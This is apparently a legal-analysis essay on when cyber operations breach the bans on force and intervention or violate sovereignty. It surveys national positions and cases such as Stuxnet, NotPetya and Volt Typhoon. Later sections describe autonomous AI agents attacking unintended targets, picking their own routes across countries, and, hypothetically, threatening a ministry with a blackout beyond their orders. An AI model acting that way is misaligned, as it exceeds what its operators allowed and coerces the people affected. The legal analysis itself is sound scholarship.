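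Some states have accepted that a loss of function could amount to an armed attack, and therefore also a use of force. Singapore gives the example of a targeted operation that causes a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure. Duration matters in several of these positions. The African Union specifies permanent disablement, and France considers that a use of force with limited or reversible effects may fall short of an armed attack.

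France has the broadest position of the major powers. It would consider treating a hack of military systems as a use of force if the aim was to weaken French defences. It would also consider treating it as force when a state finances people who carry out cyberattacks against France. This goes further than the Nicaragua judgment, in which the ICJ held that merely funding the contras was not a use of force.

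The Netherlands and Denmark only decline to rule out that economic harm could amount to a use of force. Norway is more definite, and gives the example of digital sabotage of a state's banking system. France has said that "considerable physical or economic damage" could make a cyberattack an armed attack, but its example also includes ecological disasters and numerous victims. When Schmitt and Pakkam wrote, no state had ruled out that economic harm could amount to an armed attack, but an opinion article in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, argues that financial damage, however costly, could never justify a military response.

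### Russia, China and the newest positions

Russia and China have said far less about where they draw the line. Both were members of the UN expert groups that agreed the UN Charter, including its ban on force, applies in cyberspace. But according to the Lieber Institute's outlook for 2026, they accept international law in general terms and avoid the details of how it applies to cyber warfare. EU Cyber Direct reports that China considers it unclear how self-defence applies without an international consensus. Russia has put more effort into a new treaty, and Gronke and Steinbrecher record that Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored its 2023 proposal.

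Because both governments have said little about where they draw the line, each can wait until it suffers a serious cyber operation to decide whether to call it a use of force. Other states also have little to cite against either government when it conducts its own operations.

National positions from 2025 and 2026 have not settled where the threshold lies. Slovenia treats the intentional targeting of critical infrastructure as a valuable indicator that an operation has crossed it. Colombia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Colombia’s National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), accepts that some cyber operations could be force but leaves the threshold for other states to discuss. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea also addressed force in positions they released in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

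The UN talks also did not settle when a cyber operation amounts to force. States added some detail on the use of force to their 2024 progress report. According to The National, they then removed a sentence clarifying the threshold from the final 2025 report because some delegations objected.

### The eight factors

The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors that states would probably consider when judging whether an operation that causes no obvious damage is a use of force. The Netherlands stresses that these factors are not binding legal criteria.

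Two lawyers could apply all eight factors to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose state A's military intelligence service scrambles the records of state B's main payment system. For four days, people cannot use bank cards and companies cannot pay wages, until technicians restore the records from backups. The operation injures nobody and damages no machines.

| Factor | First lawyer: this is force | Second lawyer: this is not force |
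|---|---|---|
| Severity: how serious is the harm? | Millions of people struggled to buy food and fuel | Nobody was hurt, and everything was restored |
| Immediacy: how soon did the effects appear? | Cards stopped working within minutes | The serious losses took days to build up |
| Directness: how closely did the act lead to the harm? | Scrambling the records stopped the payments | Most losses depended on how companies and customers reacted |
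| Invasiveness: how far did the operation intrude? | It reached the core of a highly secure system | Spies go just as deep without using force |
| Measurability: can the victim identify and count the effects? | B can count every failed payment | The wider economic loss is a guess |
| Military character: how closely is the operation linked to the armed forces? | A military service carried it out | The target was civilian, and no troops were involved |
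| State involvement: how closely was a state involved? | A's own service did it | Agreed |
| Presumptive legality: is this kind of act usually lawful? | States have no general freedom to sabotage banks | Economic pressure is not normally force |

The lawyers agree on what happened but disagree mainly about its severity, the only factor that the Tallinn experts thought could decide a case alone. The first lawyer measures severity by the disruption to people's lives, and the second by injury and damage. Both could find support in national positions, the first in Norway's and the second in the American examples, which all involve physical destruction.

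The factors have no fixed weights, so counting how many favour each side does not help. Denmark uses all eight, while France and Sweden have their own shorter lists. The United States adds the context and the attacker's intent, but acknowledges that intent can be hard to discern.

### Effects, instruments and targets

Every state that has addressed when a cyber operation counts as a use of force looks mainly at the operation's consequences. The two rival tests are whether the attacker used a military instrument and whether it hit critical national infrastructure.

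The Charter's history supports the instrument test. The preamble refers to "armed force", and the drafters excluded economic pressure because of its type, even though an embargo can do more harm than a border raid. The test is also easy to apply to tanks and bombs. Its great weakness is that it would probably exclude all cyber operations. Under the test, drowning a town by hacking a dam would not be a use of force, although bombing the same dam would be. This is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's view that the choice of weapon does not matter.

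The main advantage of the target test is speed, because a government that finds an intruder in its power grid would not have to wait for a blackout before classifying the operation. But the test puts a spy who copies a power company's maintenance records in the same category as a saboteur who burns out its transformers. States also have no agreed definition of critical infrastructure, as Slovenia acknowledges, so each government could protect more systems by adding them to its own list.

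An effects test treats a hacked dam and a bombed dam alike, and it can cover technologies that nobody has invented yet. The best objection is that it makes it hard to justify treating cyber operations differently from sanctions. Suppose an embargo and a cyber operation each cost a country $20 billion. Most lawyers would say that the embargo is not force, while Norway and France would at least consider calling the cyber operation force. The natural reply is that the hacker broke into something and disabled it, whereas the embargoing state only refused to trade, but this distinguishes the two by their means rather than their effects.

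The effects test is therefore strongest for physical harm, where the comparison with weapons is direct. For purely economic harm, it has to be combined with the other approaches, and many governments already combine them. Estonia cites an operation that targets critical infrastructure and also causes serious damage, injury or death. The Tallinn factors include military character, which concerns the instrument more than the harm.

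### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet is the clearest case of a cyber operation causing physical damage. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and, by the usual estimate, ruined about a thousand of them. Many reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. If saboteurs had destroyed the same machines with explosives, few lawyers would hesitate to call it a use of force.

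Whether Stuxnet was an armed attack as well as a use of force is less clear. Some of the Tallinn experts thought it was, and The National puts it in that category. The argument against is that it damaged equipment at one site and injured nobody. The American view does not distinguish between a use of force and an armed attack, so if Stuxnet was a use of force, Iran was entitled to use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence.

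NotPetya is harder to classify. In June 2017 this malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The usual estimate of the total loss is about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom and several other governments blamed the Russian military.

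NotPetya caused enormous loss of function and economic harm, but little or no direct physical damage. It would probably fall short of the American examples of a use of force, which involve death or destruction. Norway's 2021 position, which mentions crypto viruses and widespread economic effects, fits NotPetya much better. A lawyer would still have to ask whether the harm was severe enough in any one country, because the $10 billion in losses was spread across many.

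The victims avoided calling the attacks a use of force in both cases. Iran played down the damage from Stuxnet. The governments that condemned NotPetya called it reckless and destructive, and some imposed sanctions, but they did not accuse Russia of breaching Article 2(4). Brazil noted in 2021 the general understanding that no state had claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on force.

The victims may have stayed silent even if they thought the operations crossed the threshold. A government that publicly alleges force may face pressure to retaliate, and it may also restrict what its own hackers can do. Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage are force, which suggests that legal doubt was not the only reason for Iran's restraint over Stuxnet. But almost no state practice supports the broader positions on lost function and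 economic harm, so they are weak evidence of customary law.

### Cyber operations that support air strikes

In 2026 the United States used cyber operations to support strikes on Venezuela in January and on Iran in the war that began on 28 February. These cases reveal little about when a cyber operation alone counts as a use of force, because the bombs and missiles were clearly uses of force. Under Germany's position, lawyers can assess a cyber operation that is one component of a wider physical attack as part of that attack. The main legal dispute is then over whether the strikes were justified.

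The case is harder when the cyber operation succeeds but no strike follows. An agent might, for example, switch off a country's air defences for an hour, damage nothing and leave. Poland and the African Union both list deactivating a missile defence system as a possible use of force, without requiring a strike. This makes sense, because a country that cannot detect incoming missiles is exposed even if none arrive. It may also have to decide within minutes whether an attack has begun.

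### Judging the electricity company example

In version 1, state A's agent enters the network of the electricity company in state B and copies files. This would not be a use of force under any of the published positions. Slovenia treats the targeting of critical infrastructure as an indicator of force, but the classification still depends on scale and effects, and nothing has stopped working. A's secret access is also not a threat of force merely because A could use it later. Finland requires a threat to be sufficiently precise and directed at another state, and B has received no message.

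Version 2, in which the agent also disables the billing servers for six hours, is not a use of force either. The company can send its bills the next day. This is close to what Slovenia calls minor disruption, and well short of the severe disruption to the state that Norway describes.

Version 3 is the difficult case because 40,000 homes lose power for two hours. B's lawyers could argue from France's position that a military cyber command penetrated essential infrastructure and turned it off, and add that Norway specifically mentions power grids. But the blackout is short and local, and nothing needs repair. The African Union's and Poland's examples refer to permanent damage or disablement, and even Norway requires severe disruption. Version 3 therefore probably falls below the use of force.

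In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, which is several times the scale of version 3. The National classes that operation as an armed attack. However, the same article requires death, injury or substantial physical destruction on a scale comparable to a conventional attack, and a blackout of a few hours does not easily fit that description.

A few changes to version 3 could alter the answer. If a patient died because a ventilator at home lost power, Australia would consider whether the death was a reasonably expected indirect consequence of the operation, and the United States would ask whether the operation proximately caused it. If the outage lasted two weeks in winter and closed hospitals, the case for calling the operation a use of force would be strong under most states' positions, and B could plausibly claim an armed attack. France, Singapore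 and NATO would also allow B to add together the effects of linked operations. Whether it matters that A's commanders ordered only a map of the network is a separate question.

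## When a cyber operation becomes prohibited intervention

The Nicaragua judgment is again the leading statement of the rule against intervention. In it, the International Court of Justice held that funding the contras was a prohibited intervention, though not a use of force. Governments accept that the rule applies to computer networks but disagree about what counts as coercion. Under some definitions, the rule covers very little grey-zone activity.

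### The two elements

The Court identified two elements, and an operation must meet both to breach the rule. First, the operation must concern a matter the target state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the state's *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain.

In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and several allies presented Qatar with 13 demands, including that it shut down the television network Al Jazeera and close a Turkish military base. Qatar was free to decide both matters, so these demands met the first element. The states also demanded that Qatar stop its alleged support for terrorist organisations. That demand is different because a state is not free to break its international obligations.

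The second element is that the means are coercive. Paying rebels to fight a government is clearly coercive, while ordinary diplomatic persuasion is not coercive. Economic pressure is harder to classify. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held, without giving reasons, that the United States did not breach the non-intervention rule by cutting aid to Nicaragua, reducing its sugar quota and imposing a trade embargo. States still disagree about whether economic sanctions can breach the rule.

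The computer attacked in a cyber operation is often a poor indication of which government decision the attacker wants to influence. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives the example of a state that secretly uses ransomware against another country's only international port. If the attacker just wants money, it is not trying to control any government decision. But it could use the same malware, and do the same damage, to force the country to ship goods through the attacker's own logistics network, which would interfere with the country's trade policy.

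The reserved domain can also include services that private organisations provide. Schmitt's example is university education, which governments are generally free to regulate even though private institutions run it in many countries. An attack on a private electricity company could therefore meet the first element. Helping people get around a government's censorship of lawful speech would not, because human rights law limits what the government may block.

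### The dispute over coercion

On the narrow view, coercion means pressure to change what a state does. The Dutch government defines it as compelling a state to act, or not to act, in a way it would not choose voluntarily. Schmitt sets a high standard, requiring enough pressure that a reasonable state in the victim's position would no longer consider the alternative to complying viable.

On the wider view, an operation is coercive if it takes away a state's control over its own affairs. In a May 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then the UK's Attorney General, described coercion as "depriving a State of its freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely. She added that a disruptive operation might be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific act that it forced on the victim or prevented. A Lawfare commentary called this view much broader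 than the Nicaragua judgment's focus on free choice.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, notes that a minority of the Tallinn Manual experts had already taken the wider view. In 2020, Australia and New Zealand had also defined coercion in terms of loss of control. The definitions below come from Braverman's speech and the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*.

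| Position | What makes an act coercive | Must the acting state intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Compelling a state to change its behaviour | Yes |
| Australia (2020) | Depriving a state of control over inherently sovereign matters | Not addressed |
| New Zealand (2020) | Depriving a state of control over its sovereign functions | Yes, but the effects may be evidence of intention |
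| Germany (2021) | Bending a state's will by significantly influencing or thwarting its internal processes | Yes |
| Norway (2021) | Compelling a state to act against its will | Implied by its examples |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Depriving a state of control, even without a specific change in its conduct | Not addressed |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Depriving a state of the capacity for free and informed choices | Not always; coercive effects may be enough |
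| African Union (2024) | Restraining a state's will, even if it keeps some choice | Implied by the word "designed" |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Depriving a state of the ability to control or govern its affairs | Yes |

The best support for the wider view is that nearly everyone regards secretly changing the vote count in another country's election as intervention. The attacker makes no demand, and the plan works only if the victim's government notices nothing, so the government cannot be under pressure to change a policy. Funding rebels also counts as intervention, whether or not the sponsor asks the government for anything. To fit vote-rigging into the narrow definition, Schmitt has to treat the voters as the state and reason that the attacker has denied them their choice.

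The wider view is hard to limit, since any outage in a public office takes a little control away from a government. Braverman addresses this by looking at all the circumstances, including the operation's scale and effect. Germany and Ireland ask whether the operation is comparable to coercion outside cyberspace. The UK has a particular reason to want a broad rule. It does not accept that a cyber operation can be unlawful merely because it violates sovereignty, so it must rely on the rule on intervention to condemn most hostile operations below the use of force.

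The United States calls non-intervention a "relatively narrow rule". But in 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said that its lawyers had to be careful when reviewing a cyber operation, even if only a few states had publicly said they would regard it as prohibited intervention.

States also differ on whether a failed attempt can breach the rule. The African Union and Costa Rica hold that it can. This seems right, because otherwise a country with good defences would have less right to complain than a badly defended one. But Romania requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the victim's affairs, which may exclude an attempt that has no effect.

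### Elections, hospitals, stolen data and false stories

Tampering with election counts is the easiest case. The United States said in 2016 that manipulating another country's election results would be a clear violation, and Israel has agreed. Canada gives the example of disabling an election commission days before a vote. Even here, the narrow view might exclude some cases. Austria treats manipulating results as a possible intervention if the purpose is to make a state change a government policy against its will. Read literally, this might not cover rigging an election simply to put a friendlier party in power.

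The two views differ most over disabling a health service. Braverman's examples of possible intervention include shutting down hospital computers and disrupting ambulance dispatch systems, with no mention of a demand. On the narrow view, the attacker must also be trying to obtain something from the government. Norway describes a deliberate shutdown of critical infrastructure as intervention when it is meant to compel the state to take a course of action. The United States is closer to the British approach, at least in a pandemic. It says that coercive interference with vaccine research or ventilators could breach the rule.

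Stealing data is not intervention on either view if the thief only keeps and reads it. Braverman expressly distinguishes coercion from routine information-gathering. Publishing the data is harder to classify. During the 2016 US presidential election, hackers widely believed to be working for Russia stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body, and WikiLeaks published them. *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that this case may lack coercion. Wheatley, in *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy*, complains that writers often presume such conduct is intervention without explaining how it is coercive. Norway nevertheless says that a hack-and-leak operation intended to alter an election result would breach the rule.

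Schmitt argues that election disinformation is not necessarily coercive, because voters can still decide whom to vote for. Governments' positions on disinformation do not always follow from their definitions of coercion. The Czech Republic defines coercion by loss of control but generally excludes propaganda. Austria defines it more narrowly, but would find a violation if a foreign state's false corruption stories caused a government to resign. New Zealand's account of prohibited intervention includes a prolonged disinformation campaign that significantly undermines a country's pandemic response, and Costa Rica's includes lies about candidates and opinion polls.

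A lie about the voting process is easier to call coercive than a lie about a candidate. If a foreign state convinces a city's residents that the election is a day later than it is, many of them will miss their chance to vote. But they can still weigh a rumour it spreads about the mayor against everything else they know.

### Why spies and silent saboteurs often escape the rule

Most espionage falls outside the rule against intervention because it does not aim to change the victim's policy. A spy reading a foreign ministry's email usually wants the ministry to carry on as before, so that the messages stay useful. Such spying usually falls outside the rule on the wider view of coercion too, because the ministry can still make and carry out its decisions.

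Covert sabotage also falls outside the narrow view, in this case because the saboteur makes no demand. Stuxnet showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges, so Iran's government could hardly give in to pressure it did not know about. On the wider view, the sabotage did take away some of Iran's control over its nuclear programme. But the UN Security Council had already ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, so a lawyer could argue that Iran was no longer free to decide this matter.

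A state can exploit this gap by causing damage and saying nothing. Suppose a cyber operation shuts down a gas pipeline during negotiations over an energy agreement. Canada regards such an operation as intervention if it compels the victim to change its negotiating position. If the attacker never mentions the pipeline, the victim has to infer the link to the negotiations from the timing, and the attacker can deny it. New Zealand's willingness to infer intention from effects helps the victim, although an outage's effects may be consistent with several motives.

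### When the operators wanted only information

An autonomous agent may also deprive a target state of control when the agent's operators only wanted to collect information. Schmitt imagines a state that uses an autonomous capability to steal another country's vaccine research during a pandemic. The state does not want to slow the work, but the laboratories discover the theft and close temporarily to check that their data are intact, which delays the country's vaccine.

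Schmitt concludes that unintended harm of this kind is not intervention. The argument has five steps:

1. An autonomous system is not an independent actor in law. People program it and decide to use it, so a state can still intend what the system does.
2. Whether a breach requires intention depends on the particular rule, and the requirement may be implicit.
3. Intervention requires a connection between the coercion and the reserved domain: the acting state must be seeking to deprive the target of a choice.
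4. A state cannot seek this result without intending it, so intention is an implied part of the rule.
5. If an agent unexpectedly deprives a state of a choice, and the state that sent it did not intend this, there is no intervention.

The first step prevents a state from escaping responsibility merely because it used an agent. Commanders who tell an agent to stop an election intend to coerce, even if they let the agent choose how to do it.

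The third step, requiring intention, is the most open to dispute. On the narrow view, intention is almost part of the definition, because pressure to change a policy has a goal. On the wider view, a state can lose control of its affairs by accident, so requiring intention needs some other justification. Germany's reason is that the rule would otherwise be too broad. Schmitt's example supports this. A country improves the security of its networks, including a social media platform that rebels abroad use to communicate. The rebels benefit, but it would be strange to say that the country had intervened in their war.

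Costa Rica, by contrast, says that causing coercive effects may be enough without intention. This view has some appeal for victims, who suffer the same loss whatever the attacker wanted and may never see its orders. But most governments that have addressed the question require intention, including New Zealand and the Czech Republic, which take the wider view of coercion. The Australian Army paper also concludes that a state cannot breach the rule without it. Schmitt's conclusion is therefore the better reading of the present law.

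Agents also make intention harder to infer. If a human team spends a week disabling a ministry's servers, somebody probably wanted the servers disabled. The inference is weaker for an agent because it may attack a system nobody chose as a target, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal. A state that did intend to coerce could use this uncertainty as an excuse.

Suppose an agent sent only to collect information threatened a ministry with a blackout unless it released certain documents. The ministry would reasonably see this as coercion. But on Schmitt's reasoning, the threat would not be intervention if nobody in the state behind the agent had intended it. That defence would be much weaker if the operators read the message and let the agent continue.

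### The electricity company under both views

In version 1, state A's agent only copies files from the electricity company in state B. This is not intervention on either view, because B's government can still run its energy policy as it likes. If A later used the files to threaten B, the threat would need a separate assessment.

Version 2, in which the agent also disables the billing servers, is not intervention either. It does not qualify on the narrow view because A has asked B for nothing. It does not qualify on the wider view because B's government still controls its energy supply, even though one company's bills are delayed. Switzerland suggests that paralysing a systemically important company could amount to economic coercion, but six hours without billing is far from paralysis.

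In version 3, 40,000 homes lose power for two hours. Under the narrow view, this is still not prohibited intervention, because A is not trying to change any decision by B. B has a better argument under the wider view, since Braverman's list of possible interventions includes preventing the supply of power to housing. A would reply that the blackout was short and local, and that its cyber command ordered only a map of the network. The second point should defeat B's claim under the positions of New Zealand and Germany. B could rely on Costa Rica's position, under which coercive effects may be enough, but it would still have to show that such a short outage had those effects. Version 3 is therefore probably not prohibited intervention.

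The result could change if A's commanders had ordered the blackout. If they wanted B to abandon an energy agreement, a two-hour outage could be intervention even on the narrow view, particularly if they threatened to repeat it. If they wanted only to disrupt B's power supply and made no demand, B would have to rely on the wider view and show that the disruption was serious enough.

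## Whether entering a foreign network violates sovereignty

In version 3 of the electricity company example, homes in state B have lost power, but B probably has no claim that A used force or intervened. B's remaining argument is that A violated its sovereignty, which is its supreme authority over its own territory and its independence from other states. Governments disagree about whether such a violation alone can make a cyber operation unlawful, and those that think it can disagree about how much an operation must do to count as a violation.

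### A principle or a rule

The British view dates from a 2018 speech by Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, which Schmitt quotes. Wright was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty creates a specific ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, sovereignty explains why other rules exist, including the bans on intervention and force, but a state can breach only those rules. Braverman kept to this position in 2022, arguing that any prohibition on what states do must be clearly established in international law.

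The best argument for the British view is that sovereignty has led to different rules in different places. Foreign aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, foreign ships may pass peacefully through its coastal waters, and satellites may cross overhead freely. States worked out each of these rules separately, so nobody can deduce a rule for computer networks from sovereignty alone. Supporters of such a rule also disagree about whether logging in to a foreign server would break it, which helps the British case because they should be able to answer that question if the rule exists.

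The best argument that sovereignty is a binding rule comes from two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty in 1946 when its warships swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. In the Nicaragua judgment, it treated unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua as a breach of sovereignty, separately from its findings on force and intervention. The African Union relies on both judgments. Schmitt also finds support for the rule in treaties, state practice and scholarship, and calls it "the more defensible position".

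A British lawyer could argue that ships and aircraft physically enter a country, whereas a hacker can stay at home. Those who think hacking a foreign network violates sovereignty presume that international law already forbids states to act on each other's territory without permission, so anyone who wants an exception for networks has to show that states accept one. Their opponents presume that states may do whatever no rule forbids, which means the rule's supporters have to prove that states have accepted a ban on hacking in particular.

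Most governments that have taken a side accept that sovereignty is a rule that cyber operations can break. In 2024 Visek, a senior lawyer at the US State Department, counted the United Kingdom as the only state to have denied that such a rule exists. NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations also treats sovereignty as a rule, although the UK entered a reservation on that point. The case for the rule is therefore stronger than the case against it, but its content is so unsettled that a foreign ministry cannot always tell whether somebody has broken it.

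The United States has avoided taking a side. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that remote operations on computers in another country are not automatically unlawful, particularly if they have little or no effect. Government lawyers were still studying exactly when such an operation violates sovereignty. Visek gave the same answer in 2024. Between those two statements, the Pentagon's general counsel expressed some sympathy with the British view, although in 1999 the Pentagon's lawyers had assumed that sovereignty was a binding rule and asked only when a cyber operation would break it.

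*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains these positions as a trade-off. A sovereignty rule protects a state's networks but also restricts its own hackers. British and American intelligence agencies often enter foreign networks without damaging anything, and a strict rule would make those intrusions unlawful. This may explain the two governments' caution, though it does not show that their legal arguments are wrong.

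### The two bases in Rule 4

The Tallinn Manual's Rule 4 says that a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Under the commentary, an operation can violate sovereignty by infringing the victim's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions.

On the territorial basis, whether an operation violates sovereignty depends on what it does inside the country. The Tallinn experts agreed that causing physical damage remotely is a violation. They also accepted loss of function in some cases, such as when the victim has to replace parts, but they could not agree on operations that only slow a system down or delete data. If an intelligence officer travels to the country and plugs an infected USB stick into a ministry's computer, most of the experts would find a violation even if nothing breaks. Sending the same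 program over the internet might be lawful, a distinction that critics of the Manual can fairly call arbitrary.

The second basis for a violation is obstructing or taking over functions that only the state itself may perform, such as running its elections, collecting its taxes, conducting its diplomacy and enforcing its criminal law. The operation need not cause damage. If a foreign agency alters entries in a tax database, the tax office can no longer do its job, even if every machine keeps working. A foreign police force that hacks into a server to seize evidence takes over a function that belongs to the local authorities. The African Union regards such enforcement as unlawful even if it has no harmful effects.

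A claim that an operation interfered with inherently governmental functions overlaps with the rule against intervention but does not require coercion. A state that deletes another's tax records out of spite might not be trying to change any policy, but the victim could still claim a violation of its sovereignty. Governments have not agreed on which functions are inherently governmental. Elections clearly qualify, but power supply and health care are public services in some countries and private businesses in others.

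### How much has to happen

Visek found general agreement among the published positions that an operation violates territorial sovereignty only if its effects reach some threshold of harm. The African Union is the clearest exception. It holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state's territory is unlawful, regardless of the level of harm.

| Position | What violates sovereignty | Is unauthorised entry enough? |
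|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Any unauthorised access by a state | Yes |
| France (2019) | Possibly even minimally harmful operations | Arguably |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Physical damage or loss of function, including a database that stops working as intended | Not among its examples |
| Japan (2021) | Possibly physical damage to critical infrastructure, or its loss of function | Not among its examples |
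| Germany (2021) | Physical effects and harm, but not negligible effects or minor loss of function | Not addressed separately |
| Canada (2022) | Harmful effects above a negligible level, judged by their scope, scale, impact and severity | No, if the effects are negligible |
| New Zealand (2020) | Significant harmful effects in the territory | Not in every case |
| United States (2016–2024) | Still under study | Not automatically |
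| United Kingdom (2018–2022) | No separate rule | No |

Lawyers often group France with the African Union, and Kurosaki describes both as treating any unauthorised access as a violation. Visek says only that France may regard minimally harmful operations as violations. Other states set a higher threshold but leave it vague. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland acknowledge that the precise boundaries are unsettled. Canada's position, which CCDCOE reproduces, allows even some loss of function without the other state's consent if the effects are negligible.

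A strict rule is simple to apply, because a victim that finds a foreign intelligence service in its network does not have to measure the harm. The African Union also argues that a threshold of harm would favour the states with the greatest technical ability. It borrows a phrase from the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the court warned of a right that would "be reserved for the most powerful States". The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the July talks, shows why a small country might care. Kiribati, which has 120,000 people and sent three delegates, said that it could neither deter nor answer a cyberattack, and that legal rules were its only defence.

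The main argument against a strict rule is that it would make nearly every state with a capable intelligence service a habitual lawbreaker. It would also entitle victims to take countermeasures against harmless intrusions, though countermeasures must be proportionate and a harmless login would justify very little. The term "unauthorised access" is also unclear in some cases. A government agent might use a password somebody had leaked online, or open a file a ministry had left on a public server by mistake.

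Autonomous agents add a practical problem because they may pick their own route to a target, whereas a human team usually knows which machines it plans to pass through. Under the strict rule, breaking into servers in six countries to reach a seventh would be seven violations, although the operators might have thought about only one of those countries. Under Canada's or New Zealand's position, the six intermediate states would probably have no claim unless the agent caused significant harm there.

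Kurosaki argues that customary law is moving towards the strict rule. The African Union, a large bloc, has taken a firm position on unauthorised access, and Austria's 2024 position treats industrial cyber espionage as a possible breach of sovereignty. But the evidence from 2026 is mixed. At a meeting in July, Costa Rica again referred to physical damage, loss of function and interference with governmental functions. At the same meeting, 33 states put sovereignty first among the areas of law they wanted to discuss, saying that important questions about its application remained open. Egypt, Ghana and Senegal joined that statement despite the African Union's earlier position. It is too early to call the strict rule customary law.

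### Whether spying is unlawful

Many lawyers think espionage is not unlawful in itself, partly because governments that catch foreign spies tend to prosecute or expel them under their own laws without alleging a breach of international law. The Tallinn Manual takes the same view of cyber espionage. But a spy who damages a server to copy its contents may violate sovereignty, and one who reads an embassy's correspondence may breach diplomatic law.

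American reactions to a 2015 data theft fit this view. Hackers took the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. Kurosaki recalls that a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) called it "honorable espionage work". It is hard for a government to argue that an operation is unlawful when one of its own former spy chiefs has called it honorable.

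The African Union and several scholars disagree. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that spying on data held in another state violates that state's sovereignty even if it does no harm. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this approach "pure" sovereignty and contrasts it with "relative" sovereignty, under which a violation depends on the intrusion's effects. Neither view requires a special rule against espionage, because if entering the network is already unlawful, doing so to gather information does not excuse it.

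Defenders of espionage point out that states have always spied. The usual reply is that a common practice becomes lawful only if states claim a right to it, and states usually deny their spying. China denied stealing the personnel records, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached American agencies through a software supplier. Kurosaki draws on the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice explained that breaches alone do not destroy a customary rule.

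This reply works only if a rule against entering foreign networks already exists, which is the point in dispute. A government that denies hacking somebody has not taken a position on whether hacking is lawful. The victims' responses are more informative, and they have seldom called espionage alone a breach of international law. For now, most published positions support the view that copying data remotely is lawful if it has no other significant effects.

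In November 2026, hackers breached a system used to analyse public and commercially available material, affecting the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), republished from the New York Times. People familiar with the matter said the breach exposed unclassified information but no classified material. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes a source who said no other systems were currently at risk.

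Investigators reportedly believe that the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. They suspect China but have not established who was responsible. The use of Artex is weak evidence of China's involvement because the tool is publicly available and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses worldwide. It is also unclear how much of the intrusion Artex carried out without human direction.

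If a state was responsible, the breach would be unlawful from the moment of entry under the African Union's position. Under the effects-based positions, it looks like ordinary espionage, because although intelligence analysis is a governmental function, reading the analysts' material does not prevent them from working. The answer could change if the hackers had altered the data to mislead the analysts. The United States has refused to say when an intrusion violates sovereignty, which also leaves it without a ready legal complaint.

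### Spying and preparing for sabotage

Spying and sabotage often need the same access, so an agent collecting information can look to the victim exactly like one preparing an attack. If an agent copies a power company's wiring diagrams and control system settings, the files could help an analyst assess the country's energy supply or help a saboteur decide which switches to open.

The only difference between an agent used for spying and one used for sabotage may be its operators' instructions, which can change quickly. If the agent already has the right passwords and tools, it might need only a new message to go from copying files to shutting down equipment. A defender who finds it before then has no sabotage to cite as evidence, but waiting for clearer evidence could give the agent time to cause a blackout.

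The best-known example of this kind of access involves Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American agencies consider Chinese state-sponsored. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning, meaning that it was securing access in advance so it could disrupt services in a crisis. They based this partly on its targets and behaviour, which did not fit ordinary espionage. China denies involvement.

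Pre-positioning is the hardest case for an effects-based rule because the access is dangerous but has not yet harmed anything. Under the strict rule, it is unlawful at once. Under the other positions, the victim could try to argue that the cost of finding the intruders and rebuilding its systems counts as an effect. Costa Rica's examples include operations that require repairing or replacing physical components, so this argument might work if the victim had to discard equipment. But the intruder could reply that the equipment had been working normally and the victim chose to discard it.

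Dormant access also falls outside the second basis in Rule 4, because it does not interfere with any function. The United States has answered Volt Typhoon and similar groups with sanctions and indictments, which do not require a breach of international law. Kurosaki objects that these measures penalize intruders after the fact without protecting the target. They also rest on each country's domestic law, so they do not amount to a shared finding that the intrusion was unlawful.

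### AI infrastructure as a target

Governments increasingly seek to protect AI systems and the data centres that run them. The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to make them an essential service. In domestic law, such designations require operators to reduce risks and report incidents. Tsvetelina van Benthem, writing for the international law blog EJIL: Talk! in 2026, suggests in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* that these designations may also affect how the obligation applies between states. She is also concerned that a state's AI could interfere with another state's sovereignty without anyone intending it.

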